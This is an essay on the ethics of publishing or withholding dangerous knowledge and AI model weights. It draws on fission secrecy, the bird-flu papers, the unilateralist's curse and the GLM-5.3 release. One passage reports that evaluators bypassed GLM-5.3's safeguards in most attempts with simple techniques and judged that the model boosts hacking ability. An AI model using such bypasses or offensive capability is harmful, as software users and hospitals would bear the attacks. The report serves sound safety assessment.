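Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice suits a body that sets rules for everyone better than a lone researcher who can't influence the rest, as in the case of developers who each expect the others to publish.

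### Fission, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared for years that such a discovery might lead to a bomb, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's history of the episode, *Scientists with a secret*.

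Szilard's plan to delay publication nearly succeeded. By early April the Columbia group had asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers, a group in Washington had agreed to hold back later ones, and two prominent British physicists had promised support. Authors would still send papers to journals so they could later prove who had been first. But the plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published one important result, and Joliot refused. His team believed in open science, feared that others would publish first, and needed recognition to raise money. They also thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. A mistaken press report had added to their doubts by suggesting that an American group had announced the Paris team's finding first.

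The French published another paper on 22 April that convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The French team left its results in a sealed letter at the Academy of Sciences, as Europhysics News (2009) recounts. Americans kept publishing until June 1940, when a paper from Berkeley revealed an important step without its authors noticing the connection to fission. Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just begun asking journal editors to send him sensitive papers before publication, and within weeks his committee controlled everything Americans published on fission. Smyth, in *Atomic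 Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, calls the arrangement very successful and stresses that it was purely voluntary.

When Szilard asked Fermi to keep a measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, so they rejected a suitable reactor material and chose one they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the original measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can test this.

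In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that both Germany and the Western Allies must be building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to propose a Soviet one. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable.

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary scheme with a law that made almost any information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) reports that the law stopped neither the Soviet Union nor China from building a bomb. Wellerstein thinks that controls on equipment and materials did more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for a few results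 during a few years of war than for a whole subject over decades.

### Bird flu, 2011–12

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't pass easily between them. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets. The US government's biosecurity advisers spent five and a half weeks reviewing the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but restrict the methods and data.

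The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks* reports that more than 20 members of the board said the potential harm of full publication exceeded its benefits. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals agreed in principle, if the government created a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers also agreed to pause experiments of this kind.

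The compromise did not last. Kawaoka and Fouchier presented their work and data on how the virus was evolving in the wild to a meeting of experts, who recommended full publication. The board reversed its advice in March, and the government accepted the new advice on 20 April, Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. Both papers appeared in full in May and June. Medical News Today noted that the pause on research continued even so.

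The defenders in this case were health officials and virologists in many countries, and information kept from terrorists would also be kept from these defenders unless somebody set up a way to share it with them. Szilard had needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories, which mostly knew and trusted one another.

The board gave opposite advice four months apart, so its experts are perhaps not very reliable judges of such risks. But they also heard new evidence during those months, and they could act on it because the papers were still unpublished. By July the papers were out, and a decision in favor of restricting them would have come too late.

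### What secrecy can lose

Later generations inherit a secret only if somebody preserves it and eventually shares it. Shapin remarks that the keepers of official secrets sometimes lose them, or forget what they were and why they mattered. For example, the makers of FOGBANK, a classified warhead material, forgot how to produce it.

An AI company's secret methods could disappear with the company in the same way, since whoever buys its computers may have no reason to keep old training records. A patent puts a method on public record and eventually expires, while a trade secret may do neither. Rivals will probably rediscover the methods that make money, so records of failed experiments and of how a particular model was made are more likely to be lost. A historian in 2080 would need those records to understand why a model of the 2020s behaved as it did.

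Secrecy also prevents work that would have built on the hidden results. In an interview from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Lew Kowarski, a member of Joliot's team, remembered the period before the war as "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi, in which each group used the other's results. During the war, Time reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Some of that research was kept secret and some of its authors had moved to war work, but other papers were never written and so can't be recovered from any archive.

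### What AI developers still publish

AI developers publish selectively and often withhold training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek released the training methods for R1 but not the data. Even the Open Source Initiative's influential definition of open-source AI requires only "sufficiently detailed information" about the data. Some organisations publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI releases fully open models, and MIT researchers published the model Boltz-1 with its training data. Smith and colleagues say that such projects usually attract less attention than large corporate models.

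In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, calling a model fully open only if other people could rebuild it from public data by following public steps. A model adapted from open weights fails if the original training data or recipe is private. They met this standard with a model that sorts search results, mostly using a handful of chips. This shows that full openness is possible for a narrow task, but a frontier model would cost vastly more to rebuild, even with a complete recipe.

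Neither work measures what share of their own methods the leading companies publish. Counting papers wouldn't measure this either, because a company can publish often and leave out the most important steps. On this evidence, successors stand to inherit many finished models, a fair number of described methods and very little of the data, so they will often be unable to check what the models learned from.

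### A right to what public knowledge produced

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft and three co-authors argue that the public might have a claim on AI if the companies that build it draw on a common inheritance. AI models learn from texts, research and art that people have produced over centuries, much of it at public expense. Patents and copyrights expire because society expects knowledge to return to the public eventually, and public libraries make it available to people who can't pay. Crowcroft and his co-authors think AI should work similarly. They note that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right of access to AI, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics calls for equitable access but is not binding.

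The "intergenerational" part of the proposal is mainly a limit on energy use. The right would combine rules for sharing AI fairly with measurements of its energy use and thresholds to prevent excess.

Their estimate of demand is very high. They assume 1.47 billion phone users who each send up to 60 requests a second, or about 88 billion a second in total. At one request a minute per user, the total would be 1/3,600 as large, and the conflict between access now and energy later would be much milder.

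The argument from public knowledge also has a gap. A company that trains a model on a library's books leaves them available to readers, unlike someone who fences off a common field and deprives others of grazing. The public's claim has to rest on fairness to contributors, or on the disadvantage of living without AI when everyone else has it. Contributors might prefer to be paid rather than given access. The argument from disadvantage is better, and it also covers people born later, who have contributed nothing yet.

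A right to access knowledge through a public service would suit dangerous knowledge better than a general duty to publish, because the service could refuse some requests. However, later generations would depend on whoever runs it.

### Between publishing and keeping secret

Researchers can publish a finding without the tools that make it easy to use. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a new insight is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves, while code helps the less skilled and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Publishing a paper without code or weights therefore keeps out many casual misusers, but also poorly funded defenders. This barrier tends not to last. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own. Later generations inherit the idea permanently, so withholding the tools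 mostly gives them more time.

Delayed publication can preserve much more. In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, sent 18 withheld letters and articles to be printed and asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether he objected. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) quotes Condon's reply that further delay "serves no useful purpose" and would hinder research. Many of the papers appeared that April, including two from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium. Two of the plutonium papers' authors later won a Nobel Prize for the work.

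Later physicists received the complete papers five years late, and the authors kept their credit. Credit matters because, under Merton's norm, recognition is the only property a discoverer can claim. Szilard had even suggested extra pay for young physicists who held back results before they had made a name for themselves. The delay ended smoothly because the war ended and an editor still had the papers. The danger from an AI method has no such obvious end, so a company that promises to publish "when it is safe" should probably also set a date for reconsidering and name a person who has to do it.

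Documents in a sealed archive can go unread for much longer. Since 1735 people have been able to leave sealed packets at the French Academy of Sciences, and their authors or heirs never opened many of them (Pour la Science, 2013). Archivists now open the packets after 100 years. One contained the earliest known intelligible recording of singing, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

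A seal with no opening date can easily outlast its purpose. In 1941 Kowarski and his colleague Hans von Halban left papers on reactors and plutonium with the Royal Society in London, to stay closed "until conditions allow". Mills (2018), in *Nuclear secrets*, reports that the envelopes stayed shut until 2007, more than 60 years after the war. Little was lost, since other physicists had published the main ideas long before.

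An AI company could archive the weights, code and training records of a model it thinks too dangerous to release, instead of deleting them. Later generations could then decide what to do with the model. But they would have to know that the archive exists, and a public catalogue would also help thieves find it.

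## Whether one actor may decide for everyone who comes later

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and gave a few partners early access. It held back the weights for about two weeks of safety tests because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI later published a risk framework with Z.AI. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By early September the model's page there, also titled *GLM-5.3*, listed about 410,000 downloads and 37 compressed versions.

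Outside assessments of GLM-5.3 came after its release, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 17 September and from Anthropic on 29 September. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could benefit too. A news summary, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), reduced this to a "major cyberattack risk".

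Z.AI made the decision. Its partners could test the model and advise, but nobody had a way to ask most of the people affected, who included everyone who depends on software that the model can attack, everyone who could use it for defence, and whoever inherits copies of the model and the methods built on it.

### What each party stood to gain

The best-known argument about such releases is between Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It began before GLM-5.3 came out. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X. The post drew more than 11 million views, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026).

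In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while developing a defence took years. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. He also denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open models as a category.

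The two men also met at a White House lunch on 29 September, the day Anthropic published its report on GLM-5.3. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings and that he answered that it was important to be honest. The warnings were about AI in general, so the account is not evidence of what Huang thought about GLM-5.3.

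All three companies had money at stake. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Lambert (2026) adds in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, written after Huang's resignation in November, that Nvidia doesn't want to depend on a few very large customers who might design their own chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Constantin counts it among the companies that would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Z.AI sells subscriptions to GLM-5.3 at $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and drew a lot of attention by announcing that its model had slightly outscored Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws.

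These interests don't make anybody's argument wrong. Some of the statements run against the speaker's interest, which makes them a little more credible. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, Amodei wrote that an American ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition but do nothing about criminals. Z.AI disclosed that its model was still well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on one test). But a company that stands to gain or lose money on the answer is a poor choice of sole judge, even if its staff are honest.

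### When any one of many can act

Even if every developer is honest and cares only about the common good, there is still a problem if each can publish without the others' agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and sprays, which affects everyone.

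Suppose a model would do more harm than good, and each developer able to publish it has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^*N*. The last column shows the chance of a mistaken release if at least two developers must favour publishing.

| Developers able to publish | At least one wrongly favours release | At least two do |
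|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 30 | 79% | 45% |

No developer in the table is careless, but the group does badly because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. To bring the group's risk back down to 5%, each developer would need an error rate of about 0.5% in a group of ten, or about 0.17% in a group of 30. Commercial pressure increases the risk. If the prospect of new customers raises each developer's chance of error to 15%, the chance that at least one of ten publishes is 80%.

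Bostrom and his co-authors propose three remedies. The first is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which helps if they disagree because they know different things. The second is for each developer to consider that its decision matters only if it is unusually optimistic, much as the winner of an auction should suspect that it has overestimated the value of what it bought. If two equally reliable developers independently examine the same evidence and disagree, the one that wants to publish has no more reason to trust its own judgement than the other's. The third is to defer to the group, for instance by majority vote. This is demanding because a developer may have to accept a decision that it still believes is mistaken.

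Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, while Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the strongest hacking models, kept theirs closed. This difference is only weak evidence that publication was a mistake and that GLM-5.3 is a case of the curse. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to keep their weights closed even if they had thought publication harmless. A developer can use the others' behaviour to correct its own judgement only if it knows what they concluded about the danger, and companies seldom publish that.

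The numbers also depend on the developers making their mistakes independently, but they use many of the same tests and read the same papers. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 5% regardless of how many developers there were, so the curse would disappear. Voting would also be useless, because no developer would vote against a wrong release. Real developers are somewhere in between, so the table probably exaggerates both the problem and the benefit of asking a second developer.

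### When any one of many can block

The same arithmetic applies if every party has a veto. Suppose a model would do far more good than harm, and ten reviewers must all approve its release. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 40% chance that nobody gets the model, and with 30 reviewers the chance is 79%. Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge this reverse problem, so their argument supports rules under which no single party can release a model or block its release, rather than inaction in general.

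In the example in the table's last column, requiring at least two of ten developers to favour a release cuts the chance of a mistaken one from 40% to 9%. The rule would almost never stop a good release, because on the same assumptions nine or ten developers would normally favour it. Asking one other party therefore greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken release, but the reduction would be smaller if that party had an interest in the answer, as Anthropic would if it voted on a Chinese competitor's model.

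The paper also raises a historical objection to deference. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, even though most of their contemporaries disapproved and institutions tried to stop them. This is a serious objection, although people are more likely to remember the mavericks who were right than those who caused harm. It has less force when an act is irreversible. Other people can answer a dissident's mistaken pamphlet, but they can't withdraw a model once it has been released.

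### Affecting later people and ruling them

A rule that satisfied every developer alive would still leave out the people who come later. Thomas Jefferson considered their position in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not deplete it, and that the dead have no authority over it. From French mortality tables he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and eight months. He concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was an act of force, not of right.

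Jefferson anticipated the reply that later people could repeal a law they disliked. He answered that a power of repeal is not equivalent to an expiry date, because factions capture assemblies, representatives take bribes, and a majority that wants change may fail to get it. Madison objected in February 1790 that some debts, such as those incurred for American independence, benefit later generations, who can fairly share the cost. He also feared the disorder of laws that kept expiring, and thought that people who live under a law without opposing it can be taken to have tacitly agreed to it.

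Jefferson's principle doesn't directly forbid releasing a model, because a published model isn't a law and people in 2045 can ignore it without breaking any rule. Most model files also become outdated long before his 19-year limit. But his worry about repeal applies more strongly to a model than to a statute. A bad law can be repealed, even if a corrupt assembly makes that difficult, but no assembly can withdraw a popular model. The cost of permanent defences also resembles a public debt, and Madison's answer justifies that cost only if the people who pay it also get a fair share of the benefit.

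Political theorists ask a related question about domination, in Pettit's sense of living at the mercy of another's will. In *Power and Future People's Freedom* (2016), Ludvig Beckman argued that greenhouse emissions do not amount to domination of future people. The emissions could still be unjust, because someone can do great harm to people without controlling them.

The case against calling the publication of a model domination is quite strong. A ruler can threaten people, change the terms and punish disobedience. Z.AI has no such power over people who have a copy of its weights. It has changed the conditions in which later people live, much as an emitter does, but it doesn't govern them.

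A critic could reply that the decision is itself an exercise of power. A single company could decide in August 2026 whether people in 2040 would live with a freely available hacking model, and nobody in 2040 can hold it to account. This objection has some merit, but it goes too far if it implies that every lasting act, including building a dam or founding a city, is a form of domination. It is more plausible if domination comes in degrees, and it is strongest where a release weakens later people's ability to govern themselves.

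A release can also put later people under the power of someone other than the developer. A criminal gang with a capable model may be able to interfere with a badly defended hospital whenever it likes, which is much closer to domination than anything Z.AI does. The developer is like someone who leaves a building's master key in the street. That person doesn't control the building, but the tenants can reasonably ask why anyone was entitled to run that risk for them.

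### The same tests for withholding

A company that keeps a capability to itself also decides for others without asking them. Anthropic chose which defenders could use Mythos Preview, and later restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Z.AI criticised this arrangement when it announced GLM-5.3, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall reports a similar complaint from Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge. She says some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but researchers who study attacks find it much harder to get.

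By the domination test, withholding a model can look worse than releasing it. The owner of a closed model can use its control over the same people repeatedly, while a developer that publishes its model uses its power once and gives most of it up. Withholding can thus concentrate power, which is a harm in its own right and could outlast the company's founders. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubted whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems.

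One objection is that a company isn't ruling anybody by declining to share its own product. That is right if people can get a similar product elsewhere. But if the company were the only holder of a capability that everyone needed to defend themselves, its refusal would be much more like a decision by a government, except that the company wouldn't have to answer to voters or courts.

People living in 2060 can't consent in advance to a decision to release a model or to withhold it, but they may be able to approve or reverse a decision to withhold it, as they could a law. If they know about the model and could release it but don't, Madison's idea of tacit agreement applies reasonably well. It doesn't apply to a release, because people don't agree to something they can't undo just by failing to object.

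Releasing a capability is harder to justify than withholding it if the test is whether later people would agree to the choice, but withholding does worse if they should also be independent of whoever holds the model. Neither test supports a company that withholds a capability in secret, because later people would remain under its power and couldn't object to a choice they didn't know about.

### What could stand in for consent

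If the consent of later generations were necessary, no lasting decision to publish or to withhold could be legitimate. It makes more sense to ask what would make one decision more legitimate than another. There are several possible answers, but each is incomplete.

A developer can state openly why it is publishing or withholding a model, in terms that people who don't share its interests could accept. Z.AI did some of this when it published its hacking scores and explained the delay, as did Anthropic when it explained why it limited access to Mythos Preview. Other people can then test claims such as that broad access helps defenders most, or that a two-week evaluation is long enough, whatever the developer's motive for making them. Later generations would also have a record of what the developer knew, which they would need to judge it fairly. But explaining a decision doesn't give anyone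 else the power to stop it. A developer may also have to leave out the most important evidence, because a detailed account of what its model can attack would help attackers.

An independent body can check a developer's claims. Anthropic's figures for how easily people could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards show why this matters, though it would have been better if a non-competitor had produced them before the release. Outside assessments have repeatedly come late. CAISI completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after the weights did. Z.AI's partners tested GLM-5.3 in time, but Z.AI had selected them.

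Reviewers can also disagree about how alarming a result is. In July the US and British institutes jointly tested another open model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks. It never ran code of its choosing on the target, which was the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, though GLM-5.3 was considerably better than Kimi K3 at building attacks. Amodei is right that developers should test such questions instead of assuming the answers, but even perfect tests would establish only what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They couldn't determine how much risk of fraud a society should accept in return for better tools for small security teams.

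A licence can also require review, though GLM-5.3's requirement is very narrow. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, organisations must pass a security review only if they have annual revenue above $10 billion and offer the model to others as a service. The rule does not address whether the model should have been released.

A government can appoint somebody to speak for people who aren't yet born. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006. Such an official could ask questions about a release that Z.AI and its customers have little reason to ask, such as who will pay for defences in 20 years. But future people can't instruct their representative or vote for a different one, so the representative has to guess partly at what they will want. In the case of GLM-5.3,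 one sincere representative might have stressed that later generations can't undo the release, and another the danger that three companies would end up owning the best models. People alive today also decide whether the office continues, and Israel's commissioner had no successor after one term.

**International agreement.** The other three procedures can work within one country or company, but copies of a model cross borders on the day of its release. Stoica doubts American restrictions because people elsewhere would get comparable models anyway. An agreement among the governments whose companies can build frontier models would meet that objection better than anything else, and it could also end the unilateralist's curse by giving the decision to the group. The executives at the White House lunch agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety, but a statement by American companies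 doesn't bind Z.AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI safety when they met that September.

Agreement among governments is slow, however, and may come too late, since the open models of 2026 were only months behind the closed ones. If every government had a veto, a single state could keep useful models closed by objecting. Governments also have their own interests, and two of them might agree to keep a model from the public while their intelligence agencies used it. Dissidents have little reason to regard their government's signature as their own consent, and people born in 2100 have no more reason to do so.

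These procedures work better together, since outside tests give a representative evidence to argue from and an agreement can create some obligation to act on the result. Part of this could have been done for GLM-5.3 with little extra delay. Z.AI had already accepted a two-week delay. If it had given the model to a government testing body on 14 August, and the body had worked as fast as CAISI did on GLM-5.2, the results would have arrived in early September, about a week after the actual release. Z.AI might not have trusted an American agency, but it could have used a Chinese one or a joint team. Anthropic could accept the same kind of review for a model it withholds, from a body that can conclude that more people should have it.

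## Leaving the decision to people who will know more

A developer that doubts its own judgement, or its right to decide for later generations, can leave the decision to them. Deferral means keeping a model closed so that better-informed people can decide later whether to publish it. Withholding a model with no plan to reconsider does not count as deferral.

The people who decide later should have more evidence about what such models do, better tests and stronger defences. Today's judgements are inconsistent. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that an update of DeepSeek's open-weight R1, published that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so both companies may have been right, but they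 had no common test to check this. A few years of work on such tests would help the people who decide next.

Later people might also have better values. This is the boldest argument for deferral, and philosophers have applied it to much larger decisions than releasing a model.

### The long reflection

In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill described a period he called the long reflection, during which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything on a vast scale that it can't undo. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his explanations from interviews. MacAskill starts from the fact that people have been confident in moral views that were badly wrong. Aristotle, for example, spent his life thinking about ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as shocking, and they can't tell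 which ones.

Under the proposal, humanity would first have to reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then keep as many choices open as possible, and in particular would not spread to other stars, while perhaps ten billion people spent 10,000 years debating what matters. In another interview MacAskill suggested a million years. He thinks even this is short compared with the billions of years that civilisation might last, like a few minutes' thought before choosing a career. He would let AI systems supply arguments but leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He said it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it.

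Toby Ord, another philosopher, included the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In passages that *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes, he guesses that the reflection should last for centuries or more. He hopes it will lead to a final answer about which future is best, but if reason can't settle every dispute, he would accept the best available compromise between the remaining views.

Critics doubt that anyone could carry this out. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, reports the objection that making humanity safe would itself require the huge irreversible decisions that people were supposed to postpone, such as those about world government. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) questions whether people could sustain the reflection for 10,000 years without harm, and whether moral philosophy works when done apart from ordinary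 life.

The economist Robin Hanson objects most strongly. He thinks many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse, so preventing irreversible change would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. But in an excerpt in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important actions. Deferring the release of a few AI models is much closer to this than to preventing all irreversible change.

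MacAskill's recent work is also less demanding. In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, he proposed aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state of society on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. In an interview with Wiblin the next month, he argued that people who try to lock in today's best guesses forever may also lock in errors they can't yet see.

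MacAskill wants humanity to reach safety before it begins the long reflection. The order matters because even a small annual risk adds up over such long periods. If the reflection had a 0.01% chance of ending early each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. A developer that defers a model release, by contrast, starts without that safety. Its rivals keep working, and one of them may make the decision for everyone by releasing a similar model next month.

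### What has to hold

Deferral makes sense only under certain conditions:

- the choice is still open when the later decision-makers get to it;
- they know more by then;
- they are free to act on what they know, and willing to;
- the delay costs less than the better decision is worth.

The first two are familiar from quasi-option value. The third is easy to take for granted. Some of the best criticism of it comes from a debate about human extinction, where one side argues that humanity should survive for now because people can always decide later that carrying on was a mistake. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post from 2023, replies that if the future goes terribly, its inhabitants will probably be unable or unwilling to make that decision, since otherwise things would not have become so bad. Lukas Gloor adds in an essay that deferral works best if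 thoughtful and modest people end up in charge, but that such people would already have avoided most of the bad outcomes.

The same is true of a closed model. A careful government that inherits the decision will use the test results well, but if the developer goes bankrupt and the weights are sold for whatever price a buyer will pay, deferral will only have given the choice to someone worse. Gloor still sees some value in keeping options open, because even careful people may learn something that surprises them. But a developer that defers should ask who is likely to hold the weights in five years, as well as what those people will know.

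### A worked example

Suppose the right decision about a model is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth 0. Today's decision-makers have a 60% chance of being right, so deciding now is worth 60 on average. Successors in five years will have a 90% chance, but if others settle the matter before then, for instance by publishing an equivalent model, the result is worth 40.

Let others settle the matter at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that the choice is still open after five years is exp(−5*r*), so waiting is worth

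90 × exp(−5*r*) + 40 × (1 − exp(−5*r*)) = 40 + 50 × exp(−5*r*).

| Yearly rate at which others settle it | Chance the choice is still open | Value of waiting | How often successors must be right for waiting to match deciding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90 | 60% |
| 5% | 78% | 79 | 66% |
| 10% | 61% | 70 | 73% |
| 20% | 37% | 58 | 94% |

Waiting five years is better than deciding now if open substitutes appear at a rate of no more than about 18% a year. For other waits, the yearly rate multiplied by the length of the wait in years has to stay below about 0.92. If two open substitutes appear each year, which is a plausible rate for skills that many companies want to sell, the longest sensible wait is about five and a half months, so five years is far too long. A three-month wait would still be worth 70 if the work done in that time raised the chance of a right decision to 90%.

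At the 5% rate, waiting is ahead by 19, so the delay is worthwhile only if people lose less than that by going without the model for those years. The lead also depends on whether the successors are free and willing to use what they know. If successors who can't or won't use their knowledge achieve only 40, the same as outsiders, waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 51% chance that the successors will use it. If those who don't use it always decide wrongly, that chance must be at least 73%.

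A developer that keeps its model closed can still publish it later, so the example fits best when the choice is between waiting and publishing now.

### Why successors might do no better

Later developers may know more than today's but be less free to act on what they know, because they may face harder competition. More companies learn to build capable models each year, and governments may come to treat these models as weapons. Under that pressure, a company could go ahead with a release it knew was a mistake, or refuse to publish something harmless because its investors depended on the monopoly.

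Developers and governments can partly deal with this by agreeing now on how the decision will be made and leaving the decision itself for later. Rivals can agree on rules for release more easily while none of them knows who will be ahead, because each might be the one who needs protection. Once one company or country has a clear lead, it has much less reason to accept limits. Such agreements also take years to negotiate, and better AI may not speed this up much. If developers and governments leave the rules until 2031 as well, people then may not have time to write them.

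Delaying a release may also shape the people who are supposed to judge the delay. Hanson worries that people living through a long reflection would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. On a smaller scale, people who have rented AI from a few companies for ten years may regard this arrangement as natural, and the companies will have had ten years to lobby for it. A release shapes people too, and a delay of months shapes them far less than a delay of decades. Letting some outsiders use the model during the delay also helps, because successors can then ask people who have worked with it.

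Another worry is that each generation will pass the decision to the next, but in the example that would be irrational. Suppose the choice is still open after five years and successors are 90% likely to be right, so deciding then is worth 90. Even if another five years would make them certain to be right, a 5% yearly rate of pre-emption would make waiting again worth only about 87. The first wait was worthwhile because there was much more to learn.

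Institutions may still put off a decision indefinitely. Hanson points out that if ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. A company's release committee could stall in the same way if every member can ask for one more study and nobody takes the blame for the delay.

Successors may also be no wiser than people today. *Reading List Preview* observes that nobody can recognise moral progress without already knowing something about what better morals look like. This is a problem for the long reflection, which aims to discover what is valuable. It matters less for a decision about a model, because much of what successors need to know is factual, such as whether the model's safeguards hold or whether hospitals have repaired their software. At the 5% rate, they need to be right only 66% of the time, which requires better test results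 but not great wisdom.

However, waiting alone doesn't produce even factual knowledge. People learned what factories do mainly by building them, so postponing the industrial revolution in 1760 until people understood it better would have delayed that understanding too. The same may be true of some effects of open models, so a developer that defers the decision needs some way to learn what a release would do without releasing the model.

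### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading articles. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI published only a small version in February, then larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

OpenAI and its research partners used the months in between to study how people reacted to the model's text and how well software could detect it. Readers found text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest. A detection program recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

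The smaller versions gave OpenAI evidence of what strangers did with a published model, which private tests could not provide. That evidence helps in judging a larger model only if the larger model resembles the smaller ones. It did in this case, but the evidence would be misleading if a larger model could suddenly do something new.

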